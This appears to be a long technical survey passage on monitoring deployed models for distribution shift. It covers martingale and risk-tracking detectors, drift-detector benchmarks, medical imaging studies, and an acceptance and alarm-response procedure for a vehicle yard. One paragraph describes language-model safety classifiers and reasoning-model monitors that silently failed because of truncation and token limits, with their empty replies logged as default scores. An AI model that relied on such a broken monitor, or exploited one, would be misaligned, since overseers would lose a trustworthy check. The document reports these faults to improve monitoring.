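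In the simulated runs without a shift, the false-alarm rate stayed within the guaranteed limit of 1%. This guarantee requires the episodes to be exchangeable and each guess to have an even chance of being right given all earlier guesses. The published proof assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable, which isn't enough. For example, if the guesses were either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, they would be exchangeable, but the martingale would pass 100 half the time. Using a fresh held-back image for every pair rules this out when the episodes are exchangeable.

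In the yard, separate trips may not be exchangeable either, because thirteen trips in a row on one evening all produce dark images. Shuffling each day's images before testing removes the order within the day, but the images still share that day's weather. The safest choice may therefore be to test one image per day, in which case an alarm would take at least 13 days.

Luo and colleagues present the method as a way to warn of gradual change, not to protect against sudden events. They argue for monitoring inputs instead of performance, using the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but works perfectly until it falls out. A monitor that measures only performance would detect nothing until then. The drawback is that recency prediction also raises an alarm when someone repaints the loading sheds.

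### Tracking risk, so that only harmful shift raises an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas take the opposite position and monitor the loss itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε.
2. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal risk.
3. As labels arrive, calculate a lower bound L_t on its average risk since deployment.
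4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

L_t has to hold at all times simultaneously, and betting provides such a bound. For each candidate value of the risk, the software runs a separate bet against that value and rules it out when the bet's capital gets large enough. L_t is the lowest value not ruled out. If the probability that U is wrong is at most 2.5%, and the probability that L_t is ever wrong is at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

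The basic betting bound assumes a constant risk. For a risk that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use another bound, which requires independent data but lets the distribution change at every step. Correlated frames violate this independence requirement too. If labels arrive late or in batches, the limit on false alarms still holds, provided the delay doesn't depend on whether the model's answer was wrong, but the alarm can't be raised until the labels arrive.

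In the experiments, how severe a shift looked was a poor predictor of whether it harmed the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then blurred the test images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits sideways. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, though it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. On photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

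They also found weaknesses in conformal martingales, even with a score that reflects the model's errors. If the shift is already present on the first day, all the new data come from the same changed distribution, so they are exchangeable and the martingale doesn't grow. The martingale also behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless.

Proving a small harm takes many labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method takes longer, on average, to detect a smaller increase in loss. Suppose the yard has 100,000 labelled reference frames with 500 errors, which gives U = 0.54%. With ε = 0.2 percentage points, L_t has to exceed 0.74%. A few hundred frames can be enough if the error rate is 2.5%. At December's rate of 0.9%, even a single test at a fixed time would typically need about 14,000 frames, or 28 days of labelling.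 A bound that holds at all times needs more, so winter may be half over before the harm is proven.

### Weighted martingales that adapt to mild shift

WATCH is meant to keep the speed of conformal martingales while ignoring shifts that the system can adapt to. Prinster and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm if the hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well, but it should if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children.

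The method corrects the p-values for changes in the inputs. It weights each reference example by

w(x) = new frequency of inputs like x / old frequency of inputs like x

A tenth of the yard's reference frames and half of its December frames are in poor light. Suppose dark frames have the highest strangeness scores, which here are based on the detector's loss. Without weights, the p-values of December's dark frames all lie below about 0.1, and an ordinary martingale grows quickly. With weights of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for poor light and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for good light, each group has half the total weight of the reference frames. The p-values of December's dark frames then spread between 0 and 0.5 and those of its light frames between 0.5 and 1, so the martingale does not grow.

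In operation, WATCH runs two martingales. One examines only the inputs, and when it grows large, a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones begins to estimate w. The other uses labels and the weighted p-values, and raises an alarm if the correction fails. (Together, the two also help diagnose the kind of shift.)

Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift into medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer as often as required. The weighted martingale adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild and medium changes but did for the most severe.

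Detection speed was measured by changing P(y|x) in three datasets and counting the cases until each method raised an alarm. Each method's chance of ever raising a false alarm was set at 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

Part of this gap arises because WATCH has to detect that the data no longer fit the old pattern, whereas risk tracking has to show that the loss has risen above a bound. The gap was much smaller when both methods controlled only the average time to a false alarm. WATCH was then faster on medical spending (102 cases against 111) and superconductors (143 against 193), and about equal on bicycle rentals (156 against 154).

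The guarantee applies only when P(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are correct, so badly estimated weights can also cause an alarm. It also requires that, given the collection of past observations, the next one does not depend on their order. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. The fifth adds it, along with a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem. A review of the theory using the AI model Claude Opus 5 led Prinster and colleagues to the gap. They report that their practical results are unaffected because the null hypothesis in their experiments meets the condition. Consecutive video frames do not meet it, since each frame resembles the one just before it.

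A more basic problem for the yard is that a shift can be easy to adapt to and still be harmful. Winter is a covariate shift, so with the right weights WATCH would raise no alarm while the error rate rose above the yard's limit. A model that outputs prediction intervals can widen them when cases get harder, but a vehicle must either brake or not. The yard would still need to track its risk directly.

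### The case for valid monitoring in digital health

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace informal checks with tests that have stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Clinicians often check performance by hand and irregularly, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. Tests with stated error rates are also reproducible, and the FDA's guidance on medical software already emphasises statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance.

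Dolin and colleagues propose first testing for a change in the data. If a test finds one, a second test checks whether performance has fallen below a required minimum or by more than a tolerance the hospital chose in advance. A further step looks for the patients most affected. The researchers also suggest testing the joint distribution of the inputs and a marker for whether each prediction was right. This can reveal a failure in one group of patients even when gains elsewhere keep average performance constant.

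They prefer two-sample tests over conformal martingales, partly because martingales assume exchangeability, which is fragile in hospitals, where data from the same period, site or treatment are correlated. But every two-sample test they list assumes independent data from a fixed distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability. False alarms also accumulate when a two-sample test is repeated. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month on independent data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Their objection that conformal methods can't separate covariate shift from concept drift is weaker now that WATCH addresses the problem, though WATCH doesn't identify the affected patients.

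The main practical objection is the lack of labels, which Dolin and colleagues treat as an open problem. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days, its errors on patients who don't return become known only after 90 days, and no statistical method can shorten that wait. Hospitals can use an earlier substitute, such as readmission within 30 days, or infer outcomes from billing codes. These substitutes have their own errors and can become less reliable over time, so an alarm may reflect a change in billing rather than in the model's performance. The tests can also miss slow declines in performance, and they have little statistical power when patients have many recorded features.

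Monitoring subgroups separately increases the risk of false alarms and worsens the shortage of labels. If the yard ran a martingale for each of its 20 bays with an alarm threshold of 100, the chance of ever having a false alarm could be as high as 20%. Raising each threshold to 2,000 would cap it at 1% again, but with capital growing by 5% per input, an alarm would take 156 inputs instead of 95. Each bay would also receive only about 25 of the 500 labelled frames a day, so the delay would grow from a few hours to about six days.

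## How reliable drift detectors are

The betting methods guarantee a limit on false alarms as long as their assumptions hold. The guarantees do not cover how many shifts a detector misses on real data, or how often it raises an alarm when frames arrive in bursts. Measuring either requires a test stream with a record of whether and when the data changed.

Recordings from operation seldom come with that knowledge. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, create it by adding artificial shifts to real datasets:

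1. Shuffle the dataset, so that any shifts already in it no longer have a starting point.
2. Pick a random onset between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream. The quiet data before the onset show how often the detector raises false alarms.
3. After the onset, alter the examples in a set way. For a gradual shift, the chance of altering an example rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a transition period.
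4. Repeat all of this 50 times with new shuffles and onsets.

The experiments alter the data in four ways. Dropping examples of one class at random produces label shift. Giving one class the label of another produces concept drift. Discarding every example in which a chosen feature is above its median changes the mix of inputs. The last alteration reorders the features, as would happen if someone swapped the cables of several sensors.

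Shuffling also removes patterns in time, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge. A shuffled yard stream would contain no two-minute waits in front of a foil-wrapped trailer, so a detector tested on it would seem to raise fewer false alarms than it does in service. The yard should shuffle only whole days, keeping each day's frames in order.

### Scoring the alarms

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, classify alarms using a detection window, a fixed stretch of data that begins when the shift does. The first alarm in the window is a true detection. Later alarms in the window are repeated alarms, which count neither for nor against the detector. Alarms outside every window are false. Some earlier studies counted repeated alarms as false, so a detector that signalled one shift three times could be penalised for two of the alarms.

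In a hypothetical 200-day test in the yard, the barriers arrive on day 100, the detection window lasts ten days, and the detector raises alarms on days 40, 102, 103, 106 and 150.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts detected | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Delay as a share of the window | 2 of 10 days | 0.2 |
| False alarm rate, Iovine and colleagues | 2 of the 3 alarms that aren't repeats | 67% |
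| False alarm rate, Cerqueira and colleagues | 2 in 200 days | 1 per 100 days |
| Precision, Cerqueira and colleagues | 3 of 5 alarms inside the window | 60% |

The two benchmarks define "false alarm rate" differently, and an operator who confuses the definitions could badly misjudge the workload. A daily rate is more useful for planning because it shows how often someone has to investigate a false alarm.

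Iovine and colleagues also combine the figures into one score:

M₁ = share detected × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − delay)

Here the score is 1 × 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.27. A detector with no false alarms that took just over seven days to react would get the same score. The yard would respond to these two detectors quite differently, so it needs the separate figures.

Both benchmarks average detection delay over detected shifts only, so a detector can look fast because it misses the difficult shifts. For gradual shifts, Cerqueira and colleagues extend the detection window past the end of the transition. If workers install the barriers bay by bay over 60 days and the allowed delay is ten days, an alarm on day 69 still counts as correct. The vehicles have been at risk since the first barrier went in, so the yard should measure delay from the start of the transition.

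A long window also counts more chance alarms as detections. A detector that raises alarms at random on 5% of days has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of "detecting" a shift within ten days. GMA, a detector that tracks a moving average of the errors, came close to this behavior in tests by Cerqueira and colleagues. It found 97% to 100% of the shifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

### Results on streams with known shifts

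Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, compared detectors that follow a model's errors with detectors that compare input distributions. They generated three kinds of artificial stream ten times each and measured the false-positive rate as the share of shift-free batches that set off an alarm. On abrupt shifts, ADWIN raised an alarm in the right batch every time with every classifier tested, and it had no false positives. DDM missed the shift in all ten runs of all three streams.

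Gradual shifts were much harder to detect. When the transition lasted 10,000 or 20,000 examples, the false-positive rate of the error-based detectors rose as high as 1.0, which means they raised an alarm on every shift-free batch. Uneven classes also caused problems. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms on the artificial streams, but it detected the shift late, by about 80% of the test's batches.

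The tests also included two real datasets in which earlier researchers had dated a shift. On electricity prices, where a new market rule took effect on 2 May 1997, ADWIN was again perfect. DDM was also perfect with three of the five classifiers, although it had missed every artificial shift. On flight delays, which follow a different pattern at weekends, most detectors raised an alarm on every shift-free day. The best result, a false-positive rate of 0.5, came from ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model.

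These rates come from very little data. The flight test had two shift-free days, Wednesday and Thursday, so a rate of 0.5 means one false alarm. Each artificial stream had only two shift-free batches. A detector that raises no false alarms on two independent batches could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 78% (at 95% confidence). If it raises none on the 20 batches from ten runs, the rate could still be up to 14%.

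Cerqueira and colleagues ran a larger test, with 14 detectors, seven real datasets and 50 trials for each combination of dataset and alteration. They tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. The table shows some of their results for gradual shifts. Recall is roughly the share of shifts detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Relabelled class: recall | Relabelled class: precision | Filtered feature: recall | Filtered feature: precision |
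|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 59% | 23% | 19% | 9% |
| STEPD | 54% | 23% | 19% | 11% |
| ADWIN | 27% | 5% | 24% | 7% |
| CUSUM | 11% | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| DDM | 78% | 6% | 89% | 7% |
| GMA | 100% | 8% | 100% | 7% |
| ABCD, inputs only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, performed best overall, but more than three-quarters of their alarms on the relabelled streams were false. Abrupt shifts were generally easier to detect, but SEED detected only 58% of the abrupt relabellings.

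The detector in the last row uses only the inputs, so it couldn't detect the relabelled class. Filtering does change the inputs, but the detector lacked the statistical power to detect that change reliably. It was nearly perfect when the features abruptly swapped places, but that is a far more drastic change than most real ones.

Drift detectors might work better at the yard than these figures suggest. In this test, the classifier kept learning from every example, including those after the shift, so its errors fell again even without an alarm. The yard's obstacle detector doesn't change between releases, so its errors would continue until someone acted. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also left their classifiers unchanged, which may be one reason ADWIN did better in their tests.

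### How the monitored model changes the ranking

An error-based detector receives its data through a model, and changing the model can reverse a ranking. Iovine and colleagues showed this on one type of artificial stream with gradual shifts. They scored each detector by

(mean time between false alarms / mean time to detect) × (1 − miss rate)

so that higher is better. The Hoeffding tree in the table below is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and the adaptive tree is a version that replaces branches when they start to perform badly.

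| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM ranked first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. With naive Bayes, it ranked first even though it missed 70% of the shifts, because its false alarms were about 238,000 examples apart. With the Hoeffding tree, they were about 1,400 examples apart.

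Iovine and colleagues used a very simple model to keep the choice of model from affecting their comparison of detectors. It divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. They ran ten detectors with nine settings of this model on 16 datasets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most shifts but was among the detectors more prone to false alarms, while DDM and the Page-Hinkley test raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. All detectors ran with default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

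Cerqueira and colleagues describe their ranking of drift detectors as largely stable across classifiers, but their figures include a large exception. On relabelled electricity data, the Page-Hinkley test's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, which combines several models. That moved the test from near the bottom of the ranking to joint second. The yard therefore can't rely on a published ranking unless the benchmark used a model whose errors behave like those of the yard's obstacle detector.

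### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it find more shifts but also raise more false alarms. To compare detectors fairly, one sets them all to the same false-alarm rate before counting misses. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, did this with streams of 20,000 examples that either changed halfway or stayed the same. He set each detector's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on some of the unchanged streams, then tested the detectors on other streams.

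DDM and a variant called EDDM failed at this step because they raised false alarms at every setting in the search. At its default setting, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the unchanged streams. The Page-Hinkley test reached zero false alarms only at a setting where it missed every shift in SEA, a standard artificial stream in which a decision threshold moves. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA shifts. A detector that tries to tell old inputs from new ones raised no false alarms but missed every change in P(y|x).

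Oda also rebuilt WATCH, the weighted martingale method, from its published code. It needed 34 to 51 examples to detect an obvious change of rule, far fewer than the block-based methods. But it missed three of five SEA shifts and raised false alarms on two of five fresh unchanged streams at every threshold he tried. His version used CUSUM-style resets, so Ville's inequality didn't limit its false alarms.

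Oda's own monitor performed best. It trains one classifier to tell old data from new using only the inputs, and another using both the inputs and the labels. If the second classifier does better, the monitor treats this as evidence that P(y|x) has changed. It had no false alarms and no misses, with delays of 500 to 1,650 examples. Oda chose the streams, the settings and the rules of the comparison, so someone else needs to confirm the result. He also notes that 40 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 9%.

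### Better accuracy doesn't prove detection

Many studies on real data avoid having to know when drift began by retraining the model at each alarm and checking whether its accuracy improves. This tests the alarms and the retraining together, and retraining on fresh data often helps even when nothing has changed.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared drift detectors with simple restart schedules on 11 real data streams. On electricity prices, a Hoeffding tree alone was 80.2% accurate. Restarting it whenever the detector DDM raised an alarm increased accuracy to 86.1%, and restarting it every 60 examples without a detector increased it to 86.0%. Detectors did outperform schedules on some streams. On a stream of insect data with abrupt changes, DDM raised accuracy from 54.9% to 60.5%, while scheduled restarts lowered it to 40.0%.

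The choice of model mattered more than the choice of detector. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did better than any single tree or naive Bayes model with a detector, even when the forests had no detector and were retrained at fixed intervals. On one stream of data about forest types, consecutive examples had the same label 91.4% of the time, so repeating the previous label beat every method.

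*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten detectors that need no labels and tested seven on real data streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended on chance. Gower-Winter and colleagues highlight the paper's finding that detectors that raised more alarms tended to give better accuracy, up to a point. Because such a test rewards frequent alarms, it is of little use to an operator whose staff must investigate each one.

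### Shifts that a window hides

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that a detector can only measure the difference between the windows someone chose, and that this may differ from the change in the underlying data. In their example, the mean of a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10 within one window. A detector that splits the window in the middle compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, so it measures a change of 5 instead of 10. Moving the split towards the end makes the newer part represent the present more accurately, but the older part then averages almost 5 and no longer represents the start.

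Any detector that compares fixed-length windows at a fixed threshold will miss some kinds of drift. Suppose a yard detector compares each window of 2,000 frames with the one before. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is then 1.36 × √(2/2,000), or 0.043. If dirt on the lenses moves the distribution by 0.001 per window, the total change after 500 windows is 0.5, but the change between consecutive windows is still only 0.001.

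Comparing each window with the original reference sample solves this case but not others. A camera fault that lasts ten minutes a day affects 0.7% of the frames in a one-day window, so it moves the distribution by at most 0.007. The fault would be easier to find in a one-hour window, but that window would hold fewer frames and so be worse for detecting small, lasting changes. Running windows of several lengths catches some of the changes that a single length would miss, but it requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

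Detectors can also miss changes confined to part of the data. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 problems built around such changes. Most benchmarks leave them out, so a good average score is weak evidence that a detector would notice a change affecting only people stepping out from behind trailers.

### Evidence from hospital images

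Rabanser and colleagues found in *Failing Loudly* that a test's power to detect a shift depends on the kind of shift and on how the software condenses the images. Some of the best later evidence comes from hospitals, because they keep dated images along with diagnoses.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A classifier checked the X-rays for 14 conditions. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores an affected patient above an unaffected one, barely changed during the first wave. A drift detector that combined the images with the classifier's outputs raised an alarm, but with a delay.

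Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to drift and that hospitals should monitor their inputs as well. The same result could also mean that the detector raised a late alarm over a change that did no measurable harm. Both readings can be right, because an average over 14 conditions can hide a problem with one of them, and in artificial shifts the scores for single conditions changed more than the averages did. An alarm of this kind is a reason to check the model on newly labelled data, as Kore and colleagues propose.

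The combined detector's sensitivity varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. Sensitivity also depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers raised the share of men, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

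Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, went further and constructed changes that couldn't do any harm. The last layer of a classifier turns the embedding h of an image into scores by the formula Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

so the embedding moves and the scores stay exactly as they were. The researchers applied three sizes of such a change to two chest X-ray classifiers. A test on a condensed version of the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, and a test on five output scores in none.

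They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by blurring, rotating or darkening them. The test on embeddings raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The extra alarms were poor evidence of harm because, in a typical case, about 87% of the change in the embeddings (measured as squared distance) lay in directions with no effect on the five scores. On unaltered images, each test raised one or two false alarms in 30 windows. That is compatible with a 5% false-alarm rate, but two in 30 is also compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 22%.

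The best signal for predicting harm depended on how the researchers measured harm. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of errors in the probabilities themselves, but it predicted losses in AUROC less accurately than assuming the average loss every time. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum average AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance, and the researchers disclose that they kept them anyway. Two other networks that passed their own quality check gave the same result for the harmless changes.

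Some drift alarms do coincide with a drop in model performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Each time its developers switched to images from another equipment manufacturer, age group or department, their drift test raised an alarm and the model's AUROC fell. These were abrupt switches to patients or machines outside the training data, whereas Kore and colleagues followed one hospital group as its patients changed.

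### Several tests a day

If a monitor runs independent tests on 14 features a day, each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm on a quiet day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

or about 187 days a year. The Bonferroni correction sets each test to 0.05/14, or about 0.36%, which brings the figure down to 4.9% of days, or 18 a year. Features of the same image usually move together, so the uncorrected rate would be below 51% in practice. The correction still keeps its promise in that case, but it is stricter than it needs to be and costs some sensitivity.

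Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days. Each day's batch came at random from the same census data as the reference sample, so nothing had changed. The Population Stability Index, with ten bins and an alarm limit of 0.2, gave these results:

| Inputs per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
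| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 |

This confirms that a fixed limit fails in small windows, but it doesn't show that 200 inputs is a safe size everywhere. With ten evenly filled bins in each of 14 independent features, chance would explain the alarms at 50 inputs, but at 100 it would cause them on only about 7 of the 30 days. The census data had alarms on many more days than that, possibly because features with a few very common values leave some bins almost empty. The yard would have to measure the effect on its own features.

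The preprint's findings on multiple testing are unreliable. Its text reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its tables show identical counts with and without the correction, for all three tests and every batch size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, supposedly run on 14 features without the correction, raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, compared with up to 15 days in 30 by the calculation above. Perhaps both sets of results used a corrected threshold. The preprint also gives 0.05/14 as about 0.007, twice the correct value.

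### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good figures can still be wrong most of the time if shifts are rare. Suppose a shift occurs on one day in 100, and a detector notices 90% of shifts and raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days. In 1,000 days, there are 10 days with a shift and 990 without:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days with a shift | 9 | 1 |
| 990 quiet days | 49.5 | 940.5 |

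Of the 58.5 alarms, 9 are true, or about 15%. If only a third of the shifts are harmful, 5% of the alarms concern a harmful one. Staff would then have to investigate 20 alarms to find one real problem, and Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore such monitors or switch them off.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising the sensitivity to 100%, which would add only one true alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.9% a day, half of the alarms would be true. One way to reduce false alarms is to require alarms on two days in a row. If results on different days are independent, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25% and the sensitivity from 90% to 81%. About three-quarters of the confirmed alarms are then true. The requirement delays each alarm by a day, and it works less well when the same cause, such as a week of fog, produces false alarms on both days.

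The share of alarms that are true also depends on how often shifts occur, which the yard's operators have to estimate from its history. Detectors look far more reliable in a benchmark where every stream contains a shift than they will in a yard that changes three times a year.

### A procedure for accepting a detector

The yard can turn this into a test that a detector must pass before anyone relies on its alarms. The limits below are examples.

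1. **Write down the requirements before looking at any results.** They might be an alarm within three days of the barriers' arrival and within 30 days of a winter that raises the error rate to 0.9%, each in at least 90% of trials, and false alarms on at most 0.9% of quiet days.

2. **Collect quiet periods.** These are recorded days on which labelled random frames show a normal error rate, with the frames in their original order. They should include harmless changes such as repainted sheds, and the yard should count alarms on those days separately. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.9%, with 95% confidence, takes about 330 independent quiet days without a single false alarm, or about 520 days with one. If the yard has only 60 clean days, it can claim a limit of 5%, and should plan for the workload that this implies.

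3. **Set the thresholds on one part of the data and test on another.** The split should separate whole months or sites, because neighbouring days resemble each other. All candidates should have the same false-alarm rate before anyone compares their misses. The calculation has to cover every test that can raise an alarm, including those for single features, bays and window lengths.

4. **Inject shifts with a known onset.** The yard can do this with frames it already has. Relabelling the soft dividers as obstacles imitates the barriers, drawing more dark frames imitates December, and dropping about two-thirds of the frames without a pedestrian imitates the canteen. Each shift needs an abrupt and a gradual version, with a random onset, and some should affect only 1% of the frames. Labels should reach the detector as late as they do in service. If it finds 45 of 50 injected shifts, the 95% interval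 for its true detection rate runs from 78% to 97%, so proving a rate above 90% takes more trials or a better result.

5. **Report misses, delay and false alarms separately.** Repeated alarms within the detection window count once, and the delay runs from the start of the shift. A useful comparison is a dummy that raises alarms at random at the same rate. At 0.9% a day, it would "find" about 9% of shifts within ten days.

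6. **Replay known events.** Last winter's recordings contain a real shift, with all the side effects that an artificial one lacks. One or two such events can't establish a detection rate, but a detector that misses them needs an explanation.

7. **Run the detector silently.** For several months, it works on live data while engineers compare its alarms with the labelled random frames, without changing the fleet's operation in response. This shows what share of the alarms is true at the yard's own rate of shifts.

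8. **Repeat the test when something it depends on changes.** A new version of the obstacle detector makes different errors and produces different embeddings, so the old thresholds may no longer fit. New cameras, a different labelling schedule or a change in how the yard samples its random frames call for a new test too.

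## Responding to an alarm and retraining from the buffer

At the rates in the earlier example, a harmful shift is behind only about 5% of the yard's alarms. Retraining after every alarm would waste most of the work and expose the fleet to the fresh mistakes of each new version. Waiting until the cause is certain is dangerous too, because a change like the steel barriers adds 20,000 wrong frames a day. The yard can avoid both problems by taking the quick and reversible steps first:

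1. Make the vehicles safe by restricting where or how fast they drive, or by putting people in control.
2. Rule out a broken sensor or a fault in the software around the model.
3. Label a random sample of recent frames to find out whether errors have risen.
4. Diagnose the cause.
5. Choose between no action, recalibration, repair and retraining.

### Securing the vehicles and checking the equipment

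*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two timescales. A sudden danger, such as a loose horse in the yard, requires a fallback within seconds, and the vehicle's own monitor has to trigger it. An alarm about the whole stream concerns later trips, so people have time to decide how the fleet should run in the meantime.

Halving a vehicle's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter and gives the detector twice as many frames before the vehicle reaches a person. The extra frames help with intermittent errors but not with the steel barriers, which the detector misreads in every frame. Closing the affected bays or requiring an operator's consent is therefore safer while the cause is unknown. The alarm in the earlier example goes off about every 17 days, so the operator needs a first response that can be repeated that often without disrupting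 the yard too much.

The equipment check comes next because it takes minutes. A change that affects only one vehicle suggests a dirty or damaged camera, and one that starts within an hour of a software release suggests that the release caused it. Engineers can also rerun stored frames through the model version recorded with them, which should reproduce the stored outputs, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, something in the software around the model has changed. Engineers need to look at fresh frames to find a camera fault, because replaying stored ones can't reveal it.

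Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes two software faults that could be mistaken for failures of the models, which were classifying requests to a language model as harmful or harmless. The study's test program cut every text after 1,000 characters. In 200 of 300 long texts, the harmful passage came after the cut, so the classifiers received only harmless text. In another test, three reasoning models, which work through hidden intermediate steps before answering, served as monitors with a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply. Each reached the limit before answering and gave no valid score in 100 attempts. The software recorded the empty replies as a default score, so the monitor appeared to be working. Retraining would have fixed neither fault. In the yard, the vehicle software should treat a missing output as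 a fault and never as "clear path".

### Confirming the alarm with labels

To confirm an alarm, the labeller checks 270 frames drawn at random from those recorded since it went off. This takes two and a quarter hours. Four or more errors count as confirmation. If e is the detector's true error rate and the frames are independent, the chance of confirmation is

P(4 or more errors) = 1 − Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(270, k) eᵏ (1 − e)²⁷⁰⁻ᵏ

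where C(270, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 270. At the normal rate of 0.5%, the chances of zero, one, two and three errors are 25.8%, 35.1%, 23.7% and 10.6%. They add up to 95.2%, which leaves a false-alarm risk of about 5%. At an error rate of 2%, the same four chances add up to only 21%, so the check catches the rise 79% of the time.

| True error rate | Average number of errors in 270 frames | Chance of confirmation |
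|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (normal) | 1.4 | 5% |
| 0.9% (December) | 2.4 | 23% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 79% |
| 2.5% (steel barriers) | 6.8 | 91% |

In 1,000 days, the earlier detector raised 58.5 alarms, 3 of them over a harmful shift. If a harmful shift raises the error rate to 2%, the check confirms about 2.4 of these 3 alarms and 2.7 of the other 55.5. Nearly half of the confirmed alarms then concern a harmful shift, compared with about one in twenty of all the alarms raised.

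The frames used to confirm an alarm have to be new. If labels raised the alarm, counting the same labels again would automatically confirm it. The frames should also come from separate moments, because 270 frames of one parked trailer amount to a single observation.

A detector that makes few errors in a batch may still have too high an error rate. With three errors in 270, the true rate could be just under 3% (at 95% confidence), so the yard should keep its restrictions and label more. The check is also weak for winter conditions, for which the earlier estimate from the share of dark frames works better.

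*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) describes software that decides when to request labels and how many. A drift detector gives the inputs an anomaly score, and the software ranks this score against all earlier ones. The higher the rank, the sooner the software makes its next label request. A maximum interval ensures that labels keep coming even when the inputs look normal. If the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a limit, the software also requests fewer labels while the estimated accuracy is far from that limit.

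Ginart and colleagues compared MLDEMON with two simpler policies on eight data streams. One requests labels at fixed intervals, and the other, Request-and-Reverify (2018), requests them only when the inputs seem to have drifted. MLDEMON had the best balance between labels and monitoring error in 19 of 24 comparisons. Request-and-Reverify sometimes did slightly better when the anomaly scores were informative, but on average it scored 62% worse than the best policy. It also has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever drift detector it uses, so in the yard it might never request a label for the steel barriers.

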